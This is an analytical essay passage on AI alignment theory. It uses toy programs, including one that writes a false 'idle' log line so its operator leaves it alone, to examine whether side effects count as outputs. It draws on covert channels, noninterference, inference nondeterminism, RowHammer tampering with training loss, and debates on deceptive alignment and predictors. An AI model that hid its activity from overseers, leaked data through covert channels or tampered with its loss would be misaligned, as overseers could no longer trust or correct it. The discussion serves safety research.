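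Kiefer gives one reason to expect a practical difference. A system that only maximises a reward has no grounds for refusing to tamper with the reward signal, whereas a person may have grounds for refusing an addictive drug. But if this difference exists, it should show up in behaviour, and researchers could test for it without a theory of hardware. Kiefer also admits that the paper's broad notion of agency seems to rule nothing out, since every physical system, including a computer chip, fluctuates at a small enough scale. Kiefer replies that a digital system has no self-organising controller at the scale of the simulated agent. The argument therefore depends on which scale is the right one.

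### Agency that appears only in side effects

Program D computes remainders correctly and makes the host's log read "idle", which leads the operator to leave the machine alone. If an observer using Orseau and colleagues' method records only the programs' answers, A, D and E all produce the same data and get the same probability of being agents. Adding the log line to the recorded outputs distinguishes D from A but doesn't make D look like an agent, because a very simple device could also write "idle" every time. The agent hypothesis would become more probable only if D's log entry varied in a way that suited some goal, for example if D stopped writing "idle" whenever the operator had watched the machine run.

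In MacDermott and colleagues' framework, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, so if D's only decision is its answer, it scores zero for the goal of being left alone. If the log line is also a decision, and the operator inspects the machine only when that line reads "ran", D scores 0.69 for that choice. But so does E, whose bug produces the same line, and so does A, which always writes "ran", as a program with the goal of being inspected would. With only one situation and two possible entries, any program that always writes the same entry gets the maximum score.

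Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't require anyone to label the log line as an action in advance, but the variables must include the line and the operator's response. The experimenters could then have the operator inspect the machine when the log reads "idle" rather than when it reads "ran". If D works out what the operator will do, and can learn of the change, it will start writing "ran" and the test will class the log line as a decision, whereas E will keep writing "idle".

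Like Starace and colleagues' idea of intent by design, the test can also distinguish D from E by their histories when D calculates nothing. Suppose D writes "idle" only because selection favoured versions that the operator left alone. Under the new arrangement, selection would have favoured versions that wrote "ran", so D and the process that produced it together form an agent whose decisions include the log line. Nothing selected for E's bug, so E's history would have produced "idle" under either arrangement. An investigator who left the log out of the diagram would miss the decision.

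## Counting side effects as outputs

A tester who compares only answers will never notice D's false log entry. The simplest repair is to treat the log as part of what D returns, by using the extended function in place of the input-output function. If X is the set of inputs, Y the set of answers and H the set of host states (the table of example programs used the same letter for a function), the input-output function is f: X → Y and the extended function is

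F: X × H → Y × H.

A definition that uses F can distinguish D from A because the two programs write different lines to the log. Hubinger's predicate for deception could take F as its input instead of a policy, and be true whenever the new log line is false. Generalisation accuracy, which Demski considers tight, would also cover D. If the correct output is the remainder together with a true log line, D is wrong on every run, so a tester would discover the error on the first.

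The repair does not separate C from A, because C's check leaves no trace in the log. Adding running time to the host state would separate them, but it would also separate A from a harmless program that finds the remainder by repeatedly subtracting 2. A tester would learn that C is slow, but not why. The repair also does not separate D from E, because they have the same extended function.

### One program on two machines

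People usually treat f as a property of the program. A machine that returns 1 when A's instructions specify 0 is broken, so every working machine gives A the same f. Side effects have no such standard. Suppose an engineer moves D to a host that writes its own log and ignores whatever programs send to it. D's instructions haven't changed, but the log now reads "ran" and D has the same extended function as A.

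The opposite can happen to A. A host might write "idle" after any run shorter than a millisecond, because its designer assumed that nothing useful could happen so quickly. On this host, A would have the extended function that D had on the first host. Under a definition based on F, A would therefore be deceptive on one machine and not deceptive on another. That is odd for a word that is supposed to describe a model, though it may suit someone approving a particular installation.

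Security researchers have met the same difficulty. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that some models of information flow need to treat programs as explicit inputs to the system. Under that approach, the machine has a single function that takes a program, its input and the host state, and a verdict applies to the program and machine together.

The extended function is also harder to test. If the host state consists of 10 bits, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 host states, so there are 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 cases to try instead of 4. Each case has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 possible results instead of 2. There are 16 possible functions f, but 2,048⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible functions F, a number with more than 13,000 digits. Every further bit doubles the number of cases, so 100 bits give about 5 × 10³⁰, and a real host has billions of bits. Testers could ignore most of those bits if they knew that the program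 neither reads nor changes them. But they can't learn that from test results alone; they would have to read the instructions or trust the operating system.

### Which changes count

Every run changes the host machine, if only by warming its chips. If every change counts as an output, almost any two programs have different extended functions, and D's false log line is just one of many differences. Counting side effects as outputs therefore requires a rule for which changes matter.

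| Rule | D's false log line | E's false log line | C's extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count what an observer can notice | Counts for anyone who reads the log | Counts for the same people | Counts for anyone who times the program |
| Count what does harm | Counts if the operator needed to know about the run | Counts on the same condition | Counts only if the delay harms someone |
| Count an effect if the step that causes it is there for its sake | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

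The first rule has to specify an observer. An operator might see only the log, while an engineer with a thermometer would see more, so a program's classification could change if the engineer got a better thermometer.

The second rule excludes most heat and delay, but harm and deception are different. A true log line can do harm, for example if a thief reads "ran" and works out which machine is worth stealing. A false log line may do no harm if the operator had no use for the information.

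The third rule treats D and E differently, as many people would want, whether D calculates what the operator will believe or has its log-writing steps only because selection favoured them. But nobody can apply the rule by looking at F alone, because F is the same for both programs. Applying it requires knowing the reasons or the history, which a definition based on functions was supposed to make unnecessary. Investigators can still use F to decide where to look for them.

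Any rule leaves some effects uncounted, and a program might use them. This problem came up in an older forum discussion about designing an AI to have as little impact on the world as possible. Suppose designers penalise the AI for any difference between the world after its chosen action and the world after a "null action", such as doing nothing. One commenter objected that the AI would always choose something that counted as the null action. It could then vary the radiation from its circuits and the timing of its display without penalty, and use both for its other goals.

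A defender of the idea replied that such effects are too chaotic to be useful. The penalty would depend on the AI's own beliefs, and the AI couldn't predict what would follow from moving its electrons one way rather than another. For example, a hurricane might happen if and only if an odd number of small events occur. If n other events are independent and each has probability p, changing one event changes the probability of a hurricane by |1 − 2p|ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that is less than two in a billion.

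This argument covers only effects that the AI can't predict. Another commenter imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question with yes or no and can foresee that "yes" will lead to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show how much the answer mattered. The AI therefore has no null action.

D's log line is more like that answer than like the hurricane, because its effect isn't chaotic. The operator reads "idle" and leaves the machine alone. A fourth rule could therefore count the effects a program can predict. It would include D's log line if D can model the operator, and exclude most of the heat's effects on the weather. But F doesn't contain what a program can predict, so this rule also needs information from inside the program.

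### Confinement and noninterference

Computer security researchers have dealt with unwanted side effects for over fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might give wrong answers or leak the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers leave the customer with evidence, as B's answer to 3 would, but a leak generally doesn't.

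Lampson lists several ways a program can leak data. It can save the data in a file, send it in a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file that another program keeps trying to use, so that each success or failure carries a bit. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a program running at the same time can detect the change in speed.

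He sorts these into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that one program can write to and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are ones the program properly uses to communicate. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the program's effect on the system's load. D's log line would travel through a storage channel, and C's extra running time could travel through a covert one.

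Lampson remarks that a suitable code can send data reliably through an effect on performance however small it is, provided it isn't zero. Suppose that an observer who measures the load guesses each bit correctly 51% of the time. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, each measurement carries

1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003 bits.

About 3,500 measurements are then enough for one bit. A rule that ignored small effects would therefore be unsafe if someone were deliberately using them.

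For Lampson, confinement is a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. Dependence on the machine is awkward for a definition, but it is useful here because operators can change the machine. He proposes that the caller should determine what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, and that the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. A host could hide C's delay by holding back every answer until a fixed time had passed. Lampson had simpler remedies in mind for storage channels, and for D the host would only need to write the log itself. But he doubts that any rigorous method can find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Shmatikov's later list of channels, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, includes power consumption.

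In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an exact definition of what it means for one party's activity to leave another's view unchanged. They called it noninterference. In the version that Rushby (1992) gives in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a machine starts in a state s₀ and may change state with each action, and every action belongs to some party. Let α be a sequence of actions and let a be a further action by a party v. Let purge(α, v) be what remains of α after deleting every action by a party that must not interfere with v. The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

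output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a).

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after the actions in α, and output(s, a) is what v sees when it performs a in state s. In other words, v sees exactly what it would have seen if the other party had done nothing.

To apply this to D, let v be the operator, whose action is to read the log, and require that the model not interfere with the operator. Suppose, as before, that the log has one line for each hour and that the host writes "idle" for any hour in which no program runs. If A runs, the operator reads "ran", but if we delete the run, the operator reads "idle", so A interferes with the operator. If D runs, the operator reads "idle", just as they would without the run. D and E pass the test, while A and C fail it.

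Anyone worried about deception would want the opposite result. Noninterference limits the flow of information, and a truthful log gives the operator information about the model. D's false entry hides the run completely, as a security engineer would want if the program's activity had to stay secret.

The operator could amend the policy to allow information through the log. Rushby shows how to define such policies, which let information flow between two parties only through named components. In his example, an encryption device sits between a private computer and a network. Message bodies must go through the cipher, addresses may bypass it, and nothing else may cross. A similar policy could let the model influence the operator only through its answers and the log. All five programs would then pass, because the policy restricts where information goes but doesn't require it to be true. Noninterference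 can therefore show whether a model has effects an observer could notice outside the permitted channels, but not whether the observer will be misled.

Noninterference sometimes also forbids effects that reveal nothing. Lecture slides from Purdue University suggest that it may be too strong because of how it treats a stream cipher. Changing a secret message changes the encrypted text, so the sender interferes with anyone who can see that text, even if they have no key and learn nothing about the message.

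Rushby's account makes testing easier. The definition covers every sequence of actions, and ten runs of a program with four inputs can go in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Rushby proves that it is enough to check three conditions on single actions, using a relation between states that look alike to an observer. First, states that look alike must give the observer the same output. Second, they must still look alike after the same action. Third, an action by a party that must not interfere with the observer must leave the observer's view unchanged. With 10 host bits, the third condition takes 4,096 checks for the model's runs, however many runs there are in a row. The second condition is needed because a run could change something that the operator can't see today but that alters the log tomorrow, and anyone who counts only visible effects has to allow for the same possibility.

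### Answers that depend on the host

The extended function also takes the host state as an input. The host may therefore influence the answer, which matters even to people who care only about answers.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the next token (a word or part of a word) that the language model scores highest. Even though no random choice is involved, the same prompt often gets different replies.

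Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

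A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software groups additions and therefore how it rounds the sums. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference may change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab drew attention to this in September 2025. According to Chugh, its experiment ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the load on the server varies unpredictably, which changes the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, all the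 completions were identical when the company used routines that group the additions in the same way whatever the batch.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. When one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempted competition mathematics problems in the 16-bit format BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The length of its reply to each problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In a 32-bit format, both standard deviations were zero.

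Those results combine the effects of hardware and batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load, giving two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three load levels. The text of the reply changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy varied by just 0.3 percentage points, so accuracy alone would hardly show that the load made a difference.

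A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause a larger change. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to Qwen3-8B got the same reply alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of 8 the reply differed from token 58 onwards. This was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format on identical hardware and found that the number format can matter too.

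Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model, D the deployment, T a set of values that stay fixed while the server is in use, and B the state of the batch. They call the output batch-invariant if it is the same for every B. This is close to a noninterference condition between users, since deleting everyone else's requests must not change this user's reply. The load on a server is a side effect of other people's requests, and it reaches this user as a hidden input. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes the differences to how the software groups a token's own sums, and not to the numerical values of other users' tokens. So the replies don't reveal what other people wrote in any direct way, though a patient user might be able to learn something about how busy the server is.

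Without batch invariance, the reply at temperature zero depends on more than the prompt. One could average over the possible host states and let f give a probability for each reply. This seems reasonable for rounding errors, but it could hide a more serious problem. For example, a version of B might answer input 3 wrongly only when server load is low. Testers who always sent their questions in large batches would never see the error, even if they tried all four inputs. None of these studies reports a model using load in this way, but they show that a reply can depend on it.

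Engineers can remove this hidden input, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. Xin and colleagues reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17% by tuning their system for each load. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the guarantee has to cover the whole serving system, not just the arithmetic, because a scheduler or a cache can also change the arithmetic's inputs. Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only within one deployment with fixed settings, so moving a large language model to another machine can change its answers as well as its side effects.

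### Where the model ends

Using F instead of f widens the boundary around the model but doesn't remove it. F includes the log, but not the operator who reads it or the room that the machine heats. Someone could widen the function again to include them, and keep widening it until it maps one state of the whole world to the next, much like Peyton Jones's model of an action. That function would no longer distinguish what the model does from everything else that happens.

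A Cartesian boundary is a fixed line between an agent and its environment, named after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Information crosses it only as observations coming in and actions going out. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, calls harmful learned programs "non-Cartesian daemons" if they violate the intended input-output protocol.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy is "playing real life". She is smaller than the world she is trying to change, is made of the same sort of parts as that world, and can alter herself. According to the article, agents like Emmy don't have well-defined input and output channels.

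It is hard to define an agent's outputs, partly because the world may contain copies of the agent. Suppose a company runs the same program on two machines that always receive the same input. Both machines do whatever the program works out. Whether the program controls one output or two depends on where we draw the boundary around it, and we can't tell which by inspecting the first machine's cables. A simpler difficulty is that heat or a stray write to memory can change the agent's parts, so either can act as an input, and anything the parts do to their surroundings can act as an output.

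People can still choose which effects to count as outputs for a particular purpose. An operator who relies on the log has good reason to count it and to ignore the breeze from the fan. But that choice reflects the operator's needs and isn't part of D's instructions. A process that selects programs by their effects won't be limited to the effects the operator counts unless somebody designs it that way.

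In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that an agent with a Cartesian boundary has to state every hypothesis as a prediction about its own observations. The laws of physics alone are therefore not a valid hypothesis. The agent also needs extremely complicated "bridge rules" that translate, say, quantum fields into the pixels of its camera.

This can lead to strange conclusions. If somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black, the agent might consider whether the laws of physics are different whenever all the pixels are black. From its point of view, this hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, because "all black" is a very simple observation. A physicist would dismiss it, since a towel over one camera is not a special event in the universe.

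In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, the agent's hypotheses describe the world from a bird's-eye view, with the agent in it. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

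The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to describe correctly. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy whose worst expected result over the set is best. If all it knows about a coin is that heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, it values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.3.

This is a theory of how an agent should reason, so it doesn't settle whether D is deceptive. But it shows that an agent can be described without first deciding which of its effects are outputs. From the bird's-eye view, a remainder on the screen and a line in the log are both events that happen because the code ran. An agent that understood the world this way could take its side effects, including those its designers never thought of as actions, into account as easily as its answers.

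## Would a model trained only to predict use side effects?

An agent that searches the universe for its own running code can treat a line in a log as something it did. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steve Byrnes proposed building nearly the opposite, a system that models much of the world without identifying itself in it. He calls a system self-unaware if its model of the world gives no special status to the system or its effects. Such a system might learn from news stories that a research project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not identify the project as itself, even if it was running on that supercomputer.

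People would use the system by asking for predictions. If they wanted a cure for cancer, it would search its model of the world for the least improbable way somebody might find one in the next ten years, and they would then try it. Byrnes thought this was about as safe as anyone could hope for. A system that doesn't know a physical machine is running it has no reason to manipulate people or preserve itself. It would also have no reason to falsify a log, as program D does, because it wouldn't know that its steps had anything to do with a log.

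One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe in this respect, but doubted that anyone knew how to build it. A model that accounts for its own effects on the world will often predict better, so training for good predictions may produce such a model. Byrnes had suggested that any system that turns inputs into an output by a deterministic computation would be self-unaware. The commenter replied that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by acting and receiving rewards, can also be a deterministic computation, and Byrnes withdrew the example. He also corrected his earlier claim about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data. The predictive program it settles on might have a concept of itself.

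In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes distinguished two kinds of knowledge that a system would need before it could use its side effects. It would need to know about its own steps, for example that it wrote a 0 into a certain register (a small store inside the processor), and about their consequences, for example that the programmers look at the register and change their behaviour. Another commenter considered keeping information about the system's effects out of its data, but expected this to be very hard. The commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from customer data and later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

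Byrnes preferred to keep the system from knowing about its own computational steps, which he saw as a problem of hardware and software design. Information about the machine can get into the system's model of the world under this approach too, if a result depends on which of two operations happens to finish first. Server load can change a chatbot's reply in a similar way.

Another objection was that evolution has no model of itself, yet behaves as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources, by filling more of the world with things that evolve. The version of D that calculates nothing about the operator is similar, since neither D nor the process that selected it needs a model of what a log is.

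### Reasons inside and outside the algorithm

By 2021, Byrnes thought that "self-awareness" was the wrong term. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he distinguishes two kinds of consequence that a step in a running algorithm can have. Within-universe consequences happen entirely inside the algorithm, as when one step produces a number that a later step uses. Fourth-wall-breaking consequences pass through something in the real world outside the algorithm. (An actor breaks the fourth wall by addressing the audience.)

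His test is to imagine running the algorithm in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The within-universe consequences would still happen for the same reasons. Program A would still compute the same remainder, but D would mislead nobody because the bunker has no operator to read the log.

Every step an algorithm takes affects the real world, if only by producing a little heat, so Byrnes classifies processing by why the steps happen. An algorithm does only within-universe processing if none of its operations is more likely to happen because of anticipated fourth-wall-breaking consequences. Otherwise, it does fourth-wall-breaking processing. He compares the incidental effects to a tornado in Kansas that a butterfly in Mexico set off three months earlier, since the tornado doesn't help explain why the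 butterfly flapped its wings.

Byrnes counts an effect as "anticipated" even if the system never explicitly predicts it. Suppose a robot that learns by trial and error moves at random and gets a reward, which makes it more likely to repeat the move. When the robot repeats the move, it does so partly because of the move's likely effect on the world. By this standard, D does fourth-wall-breaking processing whether it works out what the operator will believe or only has steps that selection kept because they misled someone. E doesn't, because nothing favoured its bug. C does if its other aim concerns the world, even though its answers are right and its log entries are true.

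One version of D can have the same instructions as E, so the definition depends partly on history. Byrnes later calls within-universe processing a property of a model's internals, which doesn't quite fit that dependence.

### Two claims about predictors

Byrnes had a low-confidence hunch that training only on prediction, with suitable precautions, produces a model that does only within-universe processing. He was much more confident that a model limited to such processing isn't dangerous.

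He also expected powerful AI to need reinforcement learning, with a predictive model of the world as one component, and he thought proving this component safe would be only a tiny step towards proving the whole system safe. Developers of today's chatbots usually add reinforcement learning after predictive training, so his claim about training covers only part of the process.

Byrnes's case for the claim about training starts with when the right answer becomes fixed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by guessing the next word of existing texts, which Byrnes calls postdiction. It couldn't make a guess come true by influencing the writer, because the writer had already finished. But suppose a system predicts at 8:00 that a train will arrive early, and training later adjusts whatever produced that prediction. This training could reward the system for making the train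 early.

Even with postdiction, a model might score better by tampering with the machine's copy of the answer or its record of the loss. It could do this with RowHammer, an attack on some memory chips in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Byrnes thinks backpropagation, the usual training method, gives some protection against this because it calculates the gradient from the operations the algorithm is supposed to perform, which don't include flipping bits by accident.

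For example, let L(θ) be the loss that the algorithm specifies for a model with one parameter, θ, and let R(θ) be the loss that the machine records. Suppose that

L(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 1,

so the best value of θ is 1. Suppose also that running the model with θ between 2.5 and 3.5 happens to flip bits that set the recorded loss to 0, and that R equals L everywhere else. If θ starts at 3, backpropagation uses the slope of L, which is 2(θ − 1) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to 2.6 and then to 2.28, where the bits no longer flip. But a method that tries other values and keeps whichever has the lowest recorded loss would stay near 3, because R is 0 there and at least 1 everywhere else.

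A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* at first thought the gradient would push towards RowHammer if it improved the loss, but accepted the argument after Byrnes distinguished the two losses. Byrnes concedes that flipped bits could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but he doubts that backpropagation would then refine the attack the way trial and error would.

This protection is incomplete because developers often train several models and keep the one with the best recorded score. In the example, this trial and error would favour a model with θ near 3 over an honest one with θ at 1. It wouldn't favour D, whose log line doesn't affect the loss, but choosing models that had caused operators no trouble might favour it.

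People can also create an incentive by accident. Byrnes imagines a model learning to postdict share prices while people secretly watch its internal predictions. When it keeps predicting a rise that doesn't come, they decide the share is cheap and buy it, which raises the price. They don't act on similar predictions of a fall, because they don't like betting against shares. Predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. It has influenced the market without using its intended output channel.

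Byrnes thinks this is probably dangerous, although every catastrophe he can think of sounds far-fetched. He suggests people leave the model's expectations alone, avoid acting on them in ways that affect its data, or tell the model what they are doing.

Even with these precautions, Byrnes doesn't rule out fourth-wall-breaking processing. Some people suspect that our world is a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, such processing has arisen inside a simulation that had none before. Byrnes hopes that a predictor would face a higher barrier, since it would have to start treating its own steps as events with effects, and he sees nothing in gradient descent that would push it to do so. He also worries that a predictor might simulate a person who tries to escape from the computer and succeeds. He finds the logic of this "pretty sound" but is mildly optimistic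 that developers can deal with it.

His claim about danger allows for a predictor that contains mesa-optimizers. He expects training to favour them, because searching through several ways of processing the data is a good way to produce a guess. If the search uses a criterion that only roughly tracks accuracy, the model will make bad guesses in unfamiliar situations until training corrects it. He considers this a failure of capability rather than safety.

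### The exchange with Hubinger

In the comments under *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Evan Hubinger objected that a model can be deceptive without breaking the fourth wall, because deception helps a model in training only through its answers, which go through the intended output channel. So he thought a within-universe mesa-optimizer could be "arbitrarily scary" unless somebody had a way to rule out deception.

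Byrnes agreed that reinforcement learning often rewards deceptive alignment. But by his definition, a model that does only within-universe processing never takes a step because of that step's anticipated effect on the world. He concluded that such a model won't steal computing power, interfere with its off switch or hurt anyone except by freak accident. Hubinger accepted the definition but not the conclusion. He argued that a model may try to affect the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He expected deception mainly because a deceptive model might be simpler than an honest one, so training might find it.

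Byrnes suspected a misunderstanding. Running a model might take a billion processor instructions, and he meant that each one happens for reasons unrelated to its anticipated effects on the world, which is a separate matter from why training selected the model. Hubinger asked whether "it's the simplest way to solve the problem" counts as an unrelated reason. He thought it should, because it concerns only the length of a description, but he also thought the simplest model could still have terrible effects.

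Byrnes answered with an example about a single weight (a parameter of the network). The weight might be 1.2345 because the highest-scoring model has that value there. It might also be 1.2345 because the hardware is vulnerable to RowHammer and the weight is part of an attack, in which case slightly different chips would have led to a different value. Both explanations can be true at once, so the first doesn't show that the model does only within-universe processing.

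Hubinger thought this was fair, but it weakened Byrnes's claim about training. Byrnes had argued that training a model only to predict wouldn't produce fourth-wall-breaking processing because nothing rewards it. If a preference for simple models can produce such processing anyway, the lack of a reward isn't enough to rule it out.

The rest of the exchange was about simplicity. Byrnes found Hubinger's argument plausible for a robot that makes widgets, since the robot has to plan in the real world to repair itself and negotiate with suppliers. Given that it can plan, the simplest successful robot might have a very simple goal, such as turning all its camera's pixels white, and make good widgets because that helps it reach the goal. But a predictor doesn't need to plan in the real world, so Byrnes expected a predictor without this ability to be simpler and just as accurate.

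He mentioned one possible objection, that planning might come with abilities a predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Hubinger replied that this was basically his objection, and they didn't discuss it further.

### Route and purpose

This disagreement comes partly from the use of two different criteria. Hubinger's opening objection is about the route by which an effect reaches the world, so anything that goes through the intended output channel is within bounds. Byrnes's definition is about purpose, so a step is out of bounds if it happens because of its effect on the world, whatever the route. A lie told to influence the user is therefore within bounds under Hubinger's criterion but out of bounds under Byrnes's.

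| | The step doesn't happen because of its effect on the world | The step happens because of its effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| The effect goes through the answer | A's remainders; B's wrong answer, if it is only a mistake | A lie told to influence the user; C's right answers, if it gives them in order to be kept |
| The effect takes another route | Heat; E's false log line | D's false log line; a RowHammer attack on the recorded loss |

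Kosoy classifies daemons by route, separating Cartesian daemons, which obey the intended input-output protocol, from non-Cartesian ones, which don't. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski relates this distinction to his areas of concern. A model that competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment is a Cartesian daemon. A model that manipulates its hardware is a non-Cartesian one, for example by using RowHammer to raise its training score or exploiting a security hole to communicate with the outside world.

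Both kinds of daemon belong in the right-hand column, because both act to affect the world. Secure hardware could stop a non-Cartesian daemon, but not a Cartesian one that misleads people through its answers. If Byrnes is right about training, a model trained only to predict would contain neither kind.

If we apply the criterion of purpose consistently, Hubinger's opening objection fails. A deceptively aligned model gives good answers so that people will keep or deploy it, and their decision is an event in the real world. Byrnes's claim about danger also becomes true almost by definition. The claim isn't completely trivial, because a model with no purposes in the world can still do harm by accident, and people can misuse a correct prediction.

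The criteria don't settle whether training on prediction produces models with purposes in the world. One possible test is to train a model twice with the same data and random numbers, on two hosts that differ only in whether they are vulnerable to RowHammer. If the parameters were identical, the vulnerability couldn't have shaped them during training. The model might still have learned about RowHammer from its training text and be able to use it later. If it did use it, the explanation would be the model's purpose rather than any reward in training.

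Demski's discussion of simplicity partly supports Hubinger. Demski says nobody knows how to prove that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a plain predictor, even though it needs goals and a way of planning as well as a model of the world. If the data describe agents, a good predictor already has to represent goals and planning, and if they are as varied as human writing, it may also have to represent things like its own training process. He suspects that a short piece of added code might turn any harmless model into a treacherous one.

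Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to direct a predictor's existing planning abilities at a goal of its own, and the resulting model predicts as well in training as a harmless model without that goal. If each extra bit halves a model's initial probability, this model is about a million times less likely than the harmless one. But 20 bits can specify about a million different goals. If each goal produces a treacherous model that predicts equally well, the treacherous models are together about as likely as the harmless one. Gradient descent doesn't choose models in exactly this way, so the calculation shows only that a treacherous model could be likely even if every one of them is more complex than the harmless model.

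### Whether choosing a computation is an action

A predictor has to decide what to compute, and one argument for expecting it to seek power treats these decisions as actions. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, attribute the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and try to rebut it. They consider systems trained to imitate people, which have to predict what a person would do. The argument runs as follows:

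1. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
2. These decisions serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
4. So the part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and take control.

Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent and consider two beliefs it might have about its choices. It might believe that they affect only the rest of the computation (Model N), or that they alter a computer on Earth and could have side effects there (Model M). It can know a lot about Earth under either model, since it has to predict people. But only a subagent with Model M believes that its own choices affect Earth before the prediction comes out.

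They argue that Model M is much more complex. To compare its options, the subagent has to work out what would happen if it made a choice it won't actually make. Knowledge of how Earth works covers only the choices the computer actually makes, so Model M needs extra rules for which part of the imagined Earth to change when the subagent considers a different choice.

Until a side channel has worked, Model N explains everything the subagent has observed. A subagent that believes Model N has no reason to look for a side channel, and one probably won't work by accident, because engineers design computers so that ordinary computations don't have stray effects of this sort.

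The extra rules resemble the bridge rules that Kosoy wants agents to do without. She considers such rules a defect in an agent's reasoning, but Cohen and Hutter think that any agent that chooses between actions needs something like them, and that the rules' complexity makes the agent safer. An agent built to search for its own running code would believe something like Model M from the beginning, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion depends on how the system represents its choices.

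The argument also applies only to side effects that the subagent plans. In Byrnes's share-price example, the model stops expecting falls because training corrects those expectations more often. It doesn't have to believe that its expectations affect the market. Training could change a subagent in the same way even if the subagent believed Model N.

Cohen and Hutter distinguish between making a plan and carrying it out, which bears on Byrnes's worry about a simulated person who escapes. To imitate someone who is planning to build computers, a model might work out which keys that person would press to send emails. Storing the list of keys in memory doesn't send the emails. Storing the list would carry out the plan only if the actions on it were changes to that same memory, which isn't how ordinary human plans work. A simulated person who set out to attack the computer running the simulation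 would come closer to this exception.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that deceptive alignment would survive imitation training. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning agents, not imitators. A deceptively aligned imitator would need one part that works out what a person would do and a scheming part that approves the result. During training, the scheming part would have to approve every time, so gradient descent should replace it with a constant or give it something useful to do. The same might happen to C's check. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive.

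Their main claim is that imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a person. But people often lie, so a good imitation of a person will sometimes lie too. If the model writes a lie only because a person would have written it there, that is within-universe processing by Byrnes's definition, but someone may still believe the lie.

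### Oracles that ignore their influence

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change what happens. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) describes an oracle that many people trust to predict the stock market. People buy when it predicts that prices will rise and sell when it predicts that they will fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either prediction would be right, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle will make.

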